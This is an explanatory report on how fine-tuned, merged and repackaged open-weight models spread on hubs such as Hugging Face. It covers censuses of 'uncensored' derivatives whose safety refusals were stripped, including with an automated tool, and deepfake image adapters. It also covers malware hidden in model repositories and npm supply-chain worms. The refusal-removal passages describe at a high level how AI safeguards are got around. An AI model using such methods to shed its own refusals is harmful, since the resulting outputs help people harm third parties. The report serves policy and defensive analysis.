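# Tracking and policing fine-tuned and merged versions of open AI models

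## What derivative models are and how hubs resemble package registries

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are a long list of numbers, about eight billion in a fairly small language model, and training adjusts them until the model does its task well. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Alibaba, Meta, Google, IBM and many others publish the weights of at least some of their models, and anyone who has the weights can change them. A derivative is a model made from one or more existing models. The model it came from is its base model, which may itself be a derivative.

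Derivatives can inherit traits from their base models, but not reliably. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026), a study of how to measure descent between language models, notes that related models can share capabilities, while further training can change or remove the safe behaviour that the original developer trained in. Finding out which models carry a given flaw, ability or licence therefore requires tracking which model came from which. Policing covers what a hosting site, a developer or a government does about a derivative that attacks its users, helps them harm other people, or breaks the base model's release terms.

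### How people make derivatives

A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on new data, which produces a complete new set of weights. An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small extra file that the user loads with the base model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights, and usually without further training. A repackaged copy is an existing model converted to another file format or rounded to lower numerical precision (quantization) so that it runs on an ordinary computer.

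An invented example shows how these derivatives can build on one another. A company publishes Heron, a general chat model with eight billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up about 16 gigabytes. A hospital group trains Heron further on nurses' questions and answers and publishes the result as Heron-Nurse, a fine-tune of the same size. A novelist publishes Heron-Noir, an adapter of perhaps 100 megabytes that makes Heron write like a crime writer and is useless without Heron. Both are second-generation models. A hobbyist adds Heron-Noir's changes to a copy of Heron, averages the result with Heron-Nurse and uploads a third-generation model, a merge called Heron-Ward. A redistributor, an account that mainly publishes repackaged copies of other people's models, then rounds Heron-Ward to four bits per weight and uploads a file of about 4 gigabytes that fits on a laptop. Someone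 who downloads this fourth-generation file may never have heard of the company that trained Heron.

Programmers also use "merge" for the hobbyist's step of folding an adapter into its own base model, which involves no second parent. A course page, *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), uses "merged model" this way. It advises beginners to release the adapter alone by default, because the file is small and stays separate from the base weights, and to state the exact version of the base model the adapter needs. From here on, a merge always has at least two parents.

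Real families resemble the invented one but are larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. One family in the paper starts from an IBM Granite language model and has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. A family without merges forms a tree, since each model has one parent. With a single merge, the family is no longer a tree. Heron-Ward, for example, descends from Heron along two separate lines. Any rule such as "a derivative inherits its parent's terms" must then account for two parents whose terms may conflict.

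Hugging Face sorts derivatives into nearly the same four groups. According to its *Model Cards* documentation, an uploader can name the base model, or several for a merge, in a field on the model's descriptive page. The site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version, unless the uploader states it. The family trees that researchers draw from this field therefore show only the parentage that uploaders declare.

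Some cases fall between the groups or outside them. Ritch lists splicing together layers from different models, and splitting models up. In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, which they can do without access to the existing model's weights. A model trained from scratch in this way is not a derivative in the sense used here, however closely it behaves like the model it imitates.

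### Hubs, registries and the size of Hugging Face

A package registry is a public index from which programmers install shared code, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The programmer types the name of a package, and an installer fetches it along with any other packages it needs. There can be dozens or hundreds of these, called dependencies.

A hub does a similar job for models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes hubs as infrastructure where users publish and download trained models, and where operators may add content scanning, model verification or rules about what they accept. Besides Hugging Face, hubs include Civitai, best known for image models, the Chinese hub ModelScope, and the library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that holds the weights, configuration files,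 the model card and a history of changes. Software projects increasingly pull models from hubs as they pull packages from registries, and *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) studies trained models as a new type of dependency.

Hugging Face held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to Düzgün (2026), who scanned all of them for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) counted 100,576 repositories with a creation date in 2022 and 1,145,805 with one in 2025, more than eleven times as many. The true rise was probably steeper, because the 2022 count most likely includes models from earlier years. Laufer and colleagues note that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date.

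The three million figure counts repositories rather than distinct models, so Heron-Ward and its laptop version would count as two. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises developers to consider putting quantized versions in a separate repository for users with limited computing power. Alibaba's Qwen family gives some idea of how much of the hub consists of derivatives. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, and users added roughly 180 to 210 more each day through the first seven months of 2026. Qwen is one family among many, and no safety team could carefully read the model cards for all its derivatives, let alone test the models.

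On 3 September 2026, the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about 12.9 billion dollars. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia hardware to build on it. Fortune (2026) reported from a regulatory filing that the parties expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027, though that depends on the competition authorities. On 28 October, Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI and a way to hurt rivals.

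The sale matters for policing because a hub's owner writes its rules. Huang says Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. If the deal closes, Nvidia will publish base models, host other people's derivatives of them, and decide which derivatives of its competitors' models may stay. Huang's pledge concerns the choice of models, hardware and suppliers, but he did not say how Nvidia would treat a derivative altered to help with crime.

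### Three different problems

People who worry about "dangerous models on Hugging Face" can have quite different things in mind, and the remedies differ too.

One worry is that a downloaded file contains malware. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, published in May 2026 by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository under the account name Open-OSS that imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release. Its creator copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a Python script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The repository reached the hub's list of trending models and passed 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though one person or automated system can account for many downloads. The AI model was there to attract downloads, and the attack itself was an ordinary script of the kind that npm and PyPI deal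 with all the time.

A second worry is a model that does what its user wants and helps that user harm someone else. Most of the argument concerns uncensored models, which are derivatives whose makers have removed the trained refusals. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals on Hugging Face, excluding repackaged copies (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). Removing refusals gives the user access to abilities the base model already had and need not teach it new ones, so the danger of an uncensored derivative depends heavily on its parent. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. An uncensored version of a much weaker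 model would comply just as readily but be much less useful to a criminal.

People disagree about whether such a model should be on a hub at all. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward granted that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but distinguished that from giving the result to everyone. Both points can be true. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The absence of refusals does not show that a model was designed for any of these purposes. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 derivative that its maker advertised for offensive cyber use. Another GLM-5.3 derivative from the same account,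 also without its refusals but with a blander name, was still there in November.

The remaining problem is a derivative that breaks its parent's licence. Suppose the company behind Heron allows commercial use only on certain conditions, and the hobbyist labels Heron-Ward with the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. The company loses control over its terms, and a business that trusts the label may face an unexpected dispute. Laufer and colleagues found that licence labels tend to drift down the generations from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive ones, or towards copyleft licences, which require altered versions to stay open on the same terms. For instance, models under Meta's Llama 3 licence tend to be upstream of models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They say the new label sometimes departs from the upstream model's terms. The drift alone does not show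 how often this happens, since some licences let people put their own changes under other terms, but it does make a derivative's label weak evidence of what its user may do.

A single upload can raise all three problems. Düzgün's scan turned up five malicious repositories, and the largest campaign had hidden a Windows trojan inside uncensored models. Each problem requires different evidence. A scanner can find a trojan without information about the model's origin, but a licence complaint depends almost entirely on which models the upload was derived from. To judge whether a model is dangerous in its user's hands, somebody has to find out what it can do and decide how much of that is acceptable.

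### How far models resemble packages

Registry operators have years of experience dealing with malicious packages. Their main controls are scanning uploads, recording who built a file and from what source code, preventing publishers from reusing an old version number for new contents, taking down bad packages, and warning the people who installed them. Hubs could copy any of these controls, but the benefits depend on assumptions that hold for packages and may fail for models.

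Users of a package registry want malicious packages removed, because these packages work by deceiving the people who install them. Once users learn the truth, they delete the package and report it. Takedowns mostly last because nobody goes looking for the package afterwards. The fake Privacy Filter fits this pattern. Uncensored models don't, because their users know what they are getting and often search for it by name. 10a Labs describes redistributors who make repackaged copies in response to users' requests. The harm falls on third parties who are not customers of the hub, such as a firm whose files somebody has encrypted for ransom, and they will rarely learn which model, if any, the attacker used. A hub that waits for complaints from its users will therefore hear about trojans but not much about uncensored models.

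Models are also harder to inspect than packages. A package consists of code, which a reviewer can read. Attackers scramble the code to slow this down, but a password-stealing package still contains an instruction that collects passwords and another that sends them away, and a reviewer who finds both has a fair idea of what the author wanted. Nobody can read eight billion weights that way. Researchers have made some progress. Stokel-Walker recounts a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request. An examiner may therefore be able to tell that someone has removed the refusals, but not why, because the weights would be the same whether the model was meant for a security tester, a novelist or a ransomware gang.

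This contrast applies only to the weights. A model's repository often also contains scripts, configuration files and a chat template, which is a short program that formats the conversation before it reaches the model. These files are text, so code review and malware scanning work on them with little change. Much of the danger to downloaders comes from them.

Packages and models also depend on their parents differently. A package usually names its dependencies and leaves the installer to fetch them, so a repair to one popular package can reach thousands of others at their next update. Adapters are somewhat similar because they need the base model to work, but a full fine-tune, a merge or a repackaged copy contains its own altered version of the parent's weights. If the company behind Heron found a serious fault and published a corrected model, Heron-Ward would keep the fault, and if the company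 deleted Heron, Heron-Ward would still work. A list of known bad files can identify exact copies of a package, because they have the same digital fingerprint as the original, but it would not help much against copies of a model, because rounding the weights changes nearly every byte of the file and leaves most of the behaviour in place.

Whether a package registry control would work for models depends on whether it relies on features that models share with packages. Checking that an account calling itself OpenAI belongs to OpenAI seems to require nothing specific to code. Removal is a harder case, since it has worked for packages partly because victims wanted them removed.

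## Counting derivatives and finding who makes and spreads them

Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000. That is about twice Hugging Face's own count. Both numbers could be right, because Alibaba may have included models on other hubs or derivatives of other derivatives. Counters also have to decide whom to credit for a derivative. According to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes, the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, after Qwen and Google's models, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized copies and versions prepared for further training. A fine-tune of Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model is a child of Unsloth's upload and a grandchild of Alibaba's.

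A safety team can work with a rough total of derivatives. Narrower facts are more useful to it, such as how many models without refusals the hub hosts and whether ten people or a thousand uploaded them.

### Family trees from declared parents

Laufer and colleagues built their map of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face's records. They fetched each public model's short structured record, which lists the model's licence, languages, task, downloads and any base model the uploader named. Then they requested the model cards one by one and found a card for 67% of the models.

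*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) reanalysed the same data, a snapshot from July 2025, and reports 3.02 million recorded parent-child links. Some pairs probably appear more than once, because the total exceeds one link per model even though merges are rare and many models have no recorded relatives. Laufer and colleagues' own analysis of family resemblance covers only fine-tunes and uses 191,072 links.

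Those links are very unevenly spread. They contain about 120 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent. A parent with 500 children accounts for 124,750 such pairs, so a total this large can only come from a small number of parents with very many children. The average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings. Most families are also shallow. Only 40,922 of the fine-tunes, roughly one in five, have a recorded grandparent, although some lines run to nearly 40 generations. A hub can therefore cover a large part of the declared fine-tunes by checking the direct children of the most popular base models.

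To study how models inherit traits, Laufer and colleagues scored how similar pairs of model records were by the words they shared, giving more weight to rare words. Related models resembled each other more than unrelated ones did, but siblings, which are fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled that parent. If each fine-tune changed its parent's traits at random, two siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent, because both sets of changes would separate them. The siblings must therefore be changing in the same direction.

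The declared task differed between parent and child models in 23% of cases, and the licence differed in 15%. Children tend to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English. Their model cards are about half as long, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

This evidence covers how uploaders describe their models, which may be a poor guide to how the models behave. It still matters that model cards have become sparser, because anyone counting a particular kind of derivative usually has to find it by searching those descriptions.

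Cebrian's results suggest that parentage can help show what a model can do when its description is thin. Cebrian used task labels to count how many fine-tunes handle images as well as text. Of 22,928 fine-tunes with a text-only parent, 50 (0.2%) were labeled as handling both, compared with 1,005 (66%) of the 1,526 whose parent already handled images. A hub looking for derivatives with a worrying ability would do well to start with the children of models that have it. Parentage is less useful for finding models whose refusals have been removed, because the parent usually still has them and any child may lose them.

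### The 10a Labs census of uncensored models

Hugging Face's records have no field showing whether a model's refusals have been removed, so 10a Labs looked for models whose makers advertise the removal. For the census it published in September 2026, its researchers searched the site for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026.

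OpenAI's GPT-5 language model then sorted the candidates. It labelled 3,471 as original uncensored models, 8,164 as repackaged copies, 547 as merges and 178 as malicious datasets. The other 5,367, or 30%, were false hits.

The 3,471 originals have 8,164 copies, an average of 2.35 each, which 10a Labs rounds to 2.4. The copies are unevenly distributed. One account, huihui-ai, had made 192 of the originals, and other people made roughly 1,800 copies of these, or more than nine per original. The remaining 3,279 originals average fewer than two copies each.

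The people who make uncensored models are mostly not the people who spread them. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61% of those had published exactly one. Only 24% of the makers had also published copies. An account called mradermacher had published 2,905 copies, Triangle104 had published 936, and a third account had published 364. Together, these three accounts had published 4,205 copies, or 52% of the total, according to 10a Labs. The third account describes itself as part of "Team mradermacher", so the three may be only two independent operations.

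Mradermacher, one of the redistributors that copy models on request, had about 3,000 discussions on its request pages. To contact the makers, a hub would have to write to a thousand accounts, most with a single upload. It could reach the redistributors behind half the copies with two or three messages, though whether it should act against them is a separate question.

10a Labs also estimates the uncensored share of each redistributor's output, but those estimates look unreliable. It gives 6% for the third account, but 364 copies out of more than 26,000 models is 1.4%.

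### Growth after an automated tool

Removing refusals used to take some knowledge of a model's internals, but Weidmann's tool Heretic, released in November 2025, automated the job. In the 22 months before its release, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month, nearly four times as many. The number of accounts making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

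The tool very likely caused part of the rise, but probably not all of it. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. In the first quarter of 2026, the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. If that share held throughout the period, people were still making about 155 models a month by other means, well above the old average of 89.

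Some of those 155 may be unlabelled products of the same tool, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of the method. The old average may also hide growth that began before November. Because the census finds models by their descriptions, a popular tool whose users put its name in their titles would raise the count partly by making uncensored models easier to find. The tool probably did speed up production a good deal, but the factor of nearly four is better read as a rough upper estimate of its effect than as a measurement.

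The choice of base model also changed. In early 2024, 1% of new uncensored repositories were built on base models from Chinese developers. By the second quarter of 2025 the share was 55%, and it has since ranged from 43% to 51%. Most of these derivatives descend from Qwen. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability rather than any special preference among the makers, and the unevenness of the family trees fits that explanation.

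### The applications on GitHub

To learn what people do with uncensored models, 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It narrowed 44,705 candidate repositories down to 1,643 applications that build in, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Of these, 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% are programs for processing documents.

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category covers programs designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, but also programs for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of lawful but unpleasant fiction. The 25% is therefore not a measure of criminal use. The scheme has no class for harmless programs, so the other 1,232 applications all count as ambiguous. Most of the applications also seem to have a small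 following, since together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, an average of about seven each.

Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before the new tool arrived, so a flood of new models cannot have started it. 10a Labs links it to the growth of the Ollama library, from which a developer can load a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, is used in 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to its place in the Ollama library. The timing suggests that a hub's catalogue and defaults can matter more than the number of uploads, though it does not prove the cause.

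### How far to trust the count

10a Labs measured neither the detector's precision (the share of models it labels uncensored that really are) nor its recall (the share of all uncensored models that it finds). GPT-5 labeled the candidates in a single pass, and nobody compared its labels with human ones. Even at 90% precision, about 350 of the 3,471 originals would be mislabeled.

Recall is the harder problem, because nobody knows how many uncensored models exist. If the hobbyist in the invented example stripped the refusals from Heron-Ward but kept the name and the old model card, no search term would match it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which 10a Labs mentions, instead used the connections between models to identify about 11,000 uncensored ones.

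The census also leaves out ModelScope, private repositories and models that people host on their own servers, which lowers its total. But 10a Labs counted repositories, and the same weights can appear in several, which can inflate the total. There is no good way to tell which error is bigger.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives a partial check on the 10a Labs count. It found 8,608 uncensored models from 1,303 accounts on Hugging Face as of 9 September 2025, including repackaged copies and merges. The comparable 10a Labs figure from six months later is 12,182, of which 3,471 were originals and the rest were copies and merges.

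On that basis the two counts are compatible, but the difference between them does not give a growth rate. Sokhansanj included models from 2023, which 10a Labs did not. Sokhansanj also used search terms such as "roleplay" and "unlock", which must catch some models with their refusals intact, and then filtered the results by model type, not purpose. If 30% of the 8,608 were false hits, as among 10a Labs's candidates, the count would fall by about 2,600.

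Unlike 10a Labs, Sokhansanj tested some of the models, sending 50 requests for harmful material to twenty of them and to five unmodified models for comparison. The uncensored models complied with 80% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19%. This suggests that the labels usually reflect a real difference in behavior. The test doesn't measure the labels' precision, however, because Sokhansanj chose the twenty partly for signs of modification rather than at random.

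In the same study, GPT-5 agreed with Sokhansanj's own classification on 99.3% of a sample of 300 replies. It saw both the request and the reply, and judged whether the reply complied. GPT-5 may be much worse at the task in 10a Labs's method, which is to decide from a model's name and a few lines of description whether somebody meant to remove the model's refusals.

Both studies find that a few accounts dominate the supply. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads (the abstract reads "top 5%", but the analysis covers five accounts) and twenty received 85.8%. Mradermacher also ranked first in this study, with 1,593 repositories and 21.5% of the downloads.

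10a Labs and Sokhansanj disagree about how much repackaged copies matter, and 10a Labs has the better case. It regards repackaging as the step that makes a model usable by application developers. Sokhansanj found that quantized models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and concluded that people mostly use the full-precision versions. That 10.1% is almost certainly too low, because downloads from Mradermacher, the largest publisher of repackaged copies, alone come to twice as much. The likely explanation is that Sokhansanj read the precision from labels and treated any model without a label as full precision.

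### Image adapters

None of these figures include image generators, which Sokhansanj left out on purpose. The main count of harmful ones comes from *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025). It relied on the "Celebrity" tag that uploaders to Civitai could give a model, which has no equivalent on Hugging Face. On inspection, nearly all models with this tag were for making realistic pictures of an identifiable person. The study found 34,439 models through the tag, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRA adapters.

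The researchers then checked a smaller set by hand, reading the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, across both hubs. About 2,080 were for making pictures of real people, and 96% of those people were women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these models and Hugging Face 197. This comparison is rough because the researchers used a different cutoff on each hub to exclude rarely used models, and on Civitai they looked only at LoRA adapters.

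Adding these 34,439 models to the 12,182 uncensored language models would make little sense. An uncensored language model is a general-purpose product, and only so many base models are worth altering. A deepfake adapter depicts one person, so the number of adapters can grow with the number of people whose photographs are online. One person in the Oxford data had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Uploads also jumped in August 2024, when Flux, a better base model, came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

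The supply is less concentrated too. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 uploaders. The busiest had published 975 models, under 3% of the total, and half had published just one. Adapters are small and need no further compression to run on a home computer, which may be why there is no intermediary like mradermacher between makers and users.

Image adapters that depict real people are easier to police in one respect. Uploaders generally name the person so that others can find the file by searching for that name. A hub can run the same search, and the person named can complain, which victims of an uncensored language model can rarely do.

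### Downloads and actual use

Tracking derivatives is manageable only because downloads are concentrated in a small number of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,875 of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while the least-downloaded models, about a million of them, together accounted for 2.4%. A hub could have people read the cards of those 2,875 models in a few weeks, but it would have to leave the rest to software.

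Users can't be relied on to police models. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected every discussion on Hugging Face up to December 2024 and found that only 8.5% of 1.12 million models had received any comments or proposed changes. A lack of comments is therefore not evidence that a model is harmless.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model, let alone what they use it for. Sokhansanj points out that one person who runs a model on a series of rented machines may download it again each time, while a company that downloads it once may serve it to thousands of customers. Use after the download usually can't be traced, because open models can run on the user's own computer without an internet connection. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, explains that their developers cannot monitor them as the owners of closed models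 can.

Some researchers fill part of the gap with figures from companies that run open models for customers. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for example, uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers pay to use many models. This data hardly helps with uncensored models, because only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter was uncensored when Sokhansanj looked in October 2025. The 1,643 applications on GitHub remain the closest thing to evidence of use, but they show only what people have built, not what anyone has done with it.

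## Recording where a model came from

The family trees and licence comparisons above use two fields at the top of a Hugging Face model card, the base model and the licence. The licence field holds a short code such as "apache-2.0" or "llama3". If a licence has no code, the uploader enters "other" and can add a name and a link.

Software often fills in these fields. Hugging Face notes that many programs that upload models add card information automatically, and the uploader can change it afterwards. The uploader can also omit the card, which Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* describes as optional.

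The site seemed to check very little of this in July 2024, when Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) collected the records of 760,460 models for *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*. They found 675 models listed as their own parent and one with the same parent listed 64 times. Another 2,501 declarations matched no model they could find. In 16,477 cases the uploader gave a parent's name without the account it belonged to. "Roberta-base", for instance, could mean Facebook's well-known language model or any of 39 others with the same name. Every model on the site has a permanent ID that would identify a parent unambiguously, but they found no one using it for that purpose.

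Package registries get more accurate dependency lists with little effort, because a package with a wrong list usually fails to install or run, and its author hears about it. An adapter with the wrong base model also fails or produces nonsense. But a full fine-tune or a merge works equally well whether its base-model field is correct or empty, so its maker has little reason to fix a mistake.

### Missing parents and changing licences

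In the 2024 data, 15.4% of models declared a base model, 37.8% declared a licence and 9.9% declared a training dataset. These shares may have risen since then as more upload programs fill in the fields. Some of the models that declared no base model have none, because their developers trained them from scratch. But among 187 of the site's most popular models, Stalnaker and colleagues identified eight quantized copies, which must have a base model, and none declared one.

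If a model has no licence code, its licence usually isn't stated elsewhere either. The researchers read the cards of the 100 most downloaded models without a code and found a licence for only 16, nine of them by following a link to GitHub. Models with the code "other" are not much better documented. In a random sample of 25, ten had blank cards.

Stalnaker and colleagues also traced lines of descent from a root model to its last known descendant. The lines had a mean length of 6.2 models and a median of 4. They are this long, even though only one fine-tune in five has a recorded grandparent, because the researchers counted every path separately and merges multiply paths. A merge of two merges, for example, descends from its roots along at least four paths. The figures also seem incomplete, because the researchers analysed 53,151 lines, while the paper's other totals imply at least 102,000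 models at the end of a line.

Parent and child had different licences in 24% of the pairs in the study. In 29% of those cases, the parent had a licence and the child had none. In another 55%, or about 13% of all pairs, both had licences but none in common. Laufer and colleagues found a similar figure, 15%, a year later. The study's percentages are approximate because its 274,104 pairs far outnumber the links in its family graph and may include datasets or repeats.

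A different licence is not necessarily a breach, but two of the changes are hard to explain innocently except as carelessness. In 11,001 pairs, the parent's licence banned commercial use and the child's was Apache 2.0, which permits it. In another 1,180, the parent's licence banned derivatives and the child's permitted them. A new licence can also drop the original's conditions. Google's Gemma licence, as Laufer and colleagues describe, requires anyone who passes on a Gemma derivative to include a copy of the terms, and it forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. Derivatives that change the licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions.

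Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models to the software that uses them. They searched GitHub for Python code that mentions any of about 9,000 popular models, confirmed that the code loads the model, and compared the model's licence with the application's. They judged that the licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one.

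The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads those AI-specific licences. For the same links, it falls to 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility table and 1.1% under a table from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues treat AI licences as requiring every downstream application to pass on the original terms. But many applications probably contain only a line of code that downloads the model when run, and it isn't clear that their developers have redistributed anything. The figure is stronger evidence that application developers ignore model licences than that a third of them have broken one.

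Even the permissive MIT, Apache and BSD licences require people who pass the work on to include the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences and found that 95.8% lacked the full text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the same audit. Programmers know how to include a licence file, so the difference probably comes from habit and from what each site encourages.

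### How a package gets a provenance record

Package registries have added a stronger kind of record that ties a file to the build that produced it and that a computer can check. Suppose a programmer maintains an npm package called leaf-table. She keeps the source code on GitHub, whose build service automatically runs scripts on rented machines to turn the code into the file that users install. She first tells npm which repository and script may publish leaf-table, an arrangement called trusted publishing. Each release then goes through four steps.

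1. The build service gives the running script a short-lived token that identifies its repository. npm accepts this token in place of a password.
2. The script creates a new signing key and shows its token to Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to that repository and script and expires within minutes. The script signs an attestation, a statement of which file came from which source code, and discards the key.
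3. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log that anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit. The log entry shows that the signature dates from the few minutes in which the certificate was valid. It also lets the programmer spot signatures that somebody else has made in her name.
4. The user's installer computes the digital fingerprint of the downloaded file and compares it with the one in the attestation. It then checks the signature and the log entry, and compares the repository and script in the certificate with the ones it expects for leaf-table.

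The final comparison is essential because anyone can get a valid certificate for their own repository. Many users skip the fourth step entirely. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, can refuse a release that has weaker evidence than an earlier one, but users have to turn this setting on. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with the setting turned on.

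npm introduced attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Estimates of their adoption differ enormously. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, surveyed npm, PyPI and two other registries and found attestations for the latest release of between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found them for 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages.

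Both can be right, because Santos-Grueiro sampled only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, chose some of them in a way that favours automated publishers, and counted a package if any of its releases had an attestation. Most packages have no attestations, but a good share of the actively maintained ones have at least one.

### Two npm worms

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud stole publishing credentials from npm programmers' machines and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. Those versions then stole credentials from people who installed them.

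Provenance should help against this. A thief with a stolen password normally uploads from another computer, so the malicious release lacks the attestation that earlier releases had. Santos-Grueiro tested this by running pnpm's rule on 12 reconstructed attacks with stolen credentials, comprising 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged 17, but the attackers could have used the access they already had to add the missing evidence to 15 of those and get them past the rule. Across all npm malware advisories since April 2023, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had earlier evidence against which a malicious release could be found weaker.

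The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It prevented installation of 1.6% of the most popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. Among the popular packages, 14 of the 16 failures came from a single security fix that semver's maintainers had published by hand for an older version of that package.

Waiting worked much better. If installers had refused every release less than a day old, they would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious ones, presumably because somebody usually notices malware within hours.

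Datadog Security Labs recounts that after the first worm, GitHub advised npm maintainers to replace their long-lived credentials with trusted publishing. TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages, used trusted publishing, but a successor worm called Mini Shai-Hulud still infected it on 11 May 2026. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises the project's own account, reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes without stealing any npm password.

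The attackers began by proposing a change to TanStack's code, which the build service ran automatically. The change left malicious files in temporary storage that the project's release script also used. When the release script next ran, the malicious code took the script's identity token from memory and used it to publish packages. GitHub (2025) had promised that these short-lived credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". Within 48 hours the worm had reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI, according to figures quoted by VentureBeat.

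All 84 versions had valid attestations. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, explains that the attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository and release script, because that script had run. VentureBeat described them as Build Level 3 attestations, but SLSA says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another through shared storage and from accessing its signing credentials. Those requirements would have blocked this route, although the source code or build instructions could still be malicious.

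Outsiders discovered the attack in about 20 minutes, partly because the malware had accidentally broken TanStack's tests. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for far longer. Both runs that published the packages were marked as failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught them.

GitHub, which runs npm, reports that it has since stopped less trusted scripts in the build service from changing storage they share with release scripts. Maintainers can now make every release wait until a person approves it (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). Since September, the approval also has to wait for a malware scan (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater, now waits three days before proposing an ordinary update. Hubs could adopt the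 approval step and the delay for new versions of popular models without using cryptography.

### Signatures and ingredient lists for models

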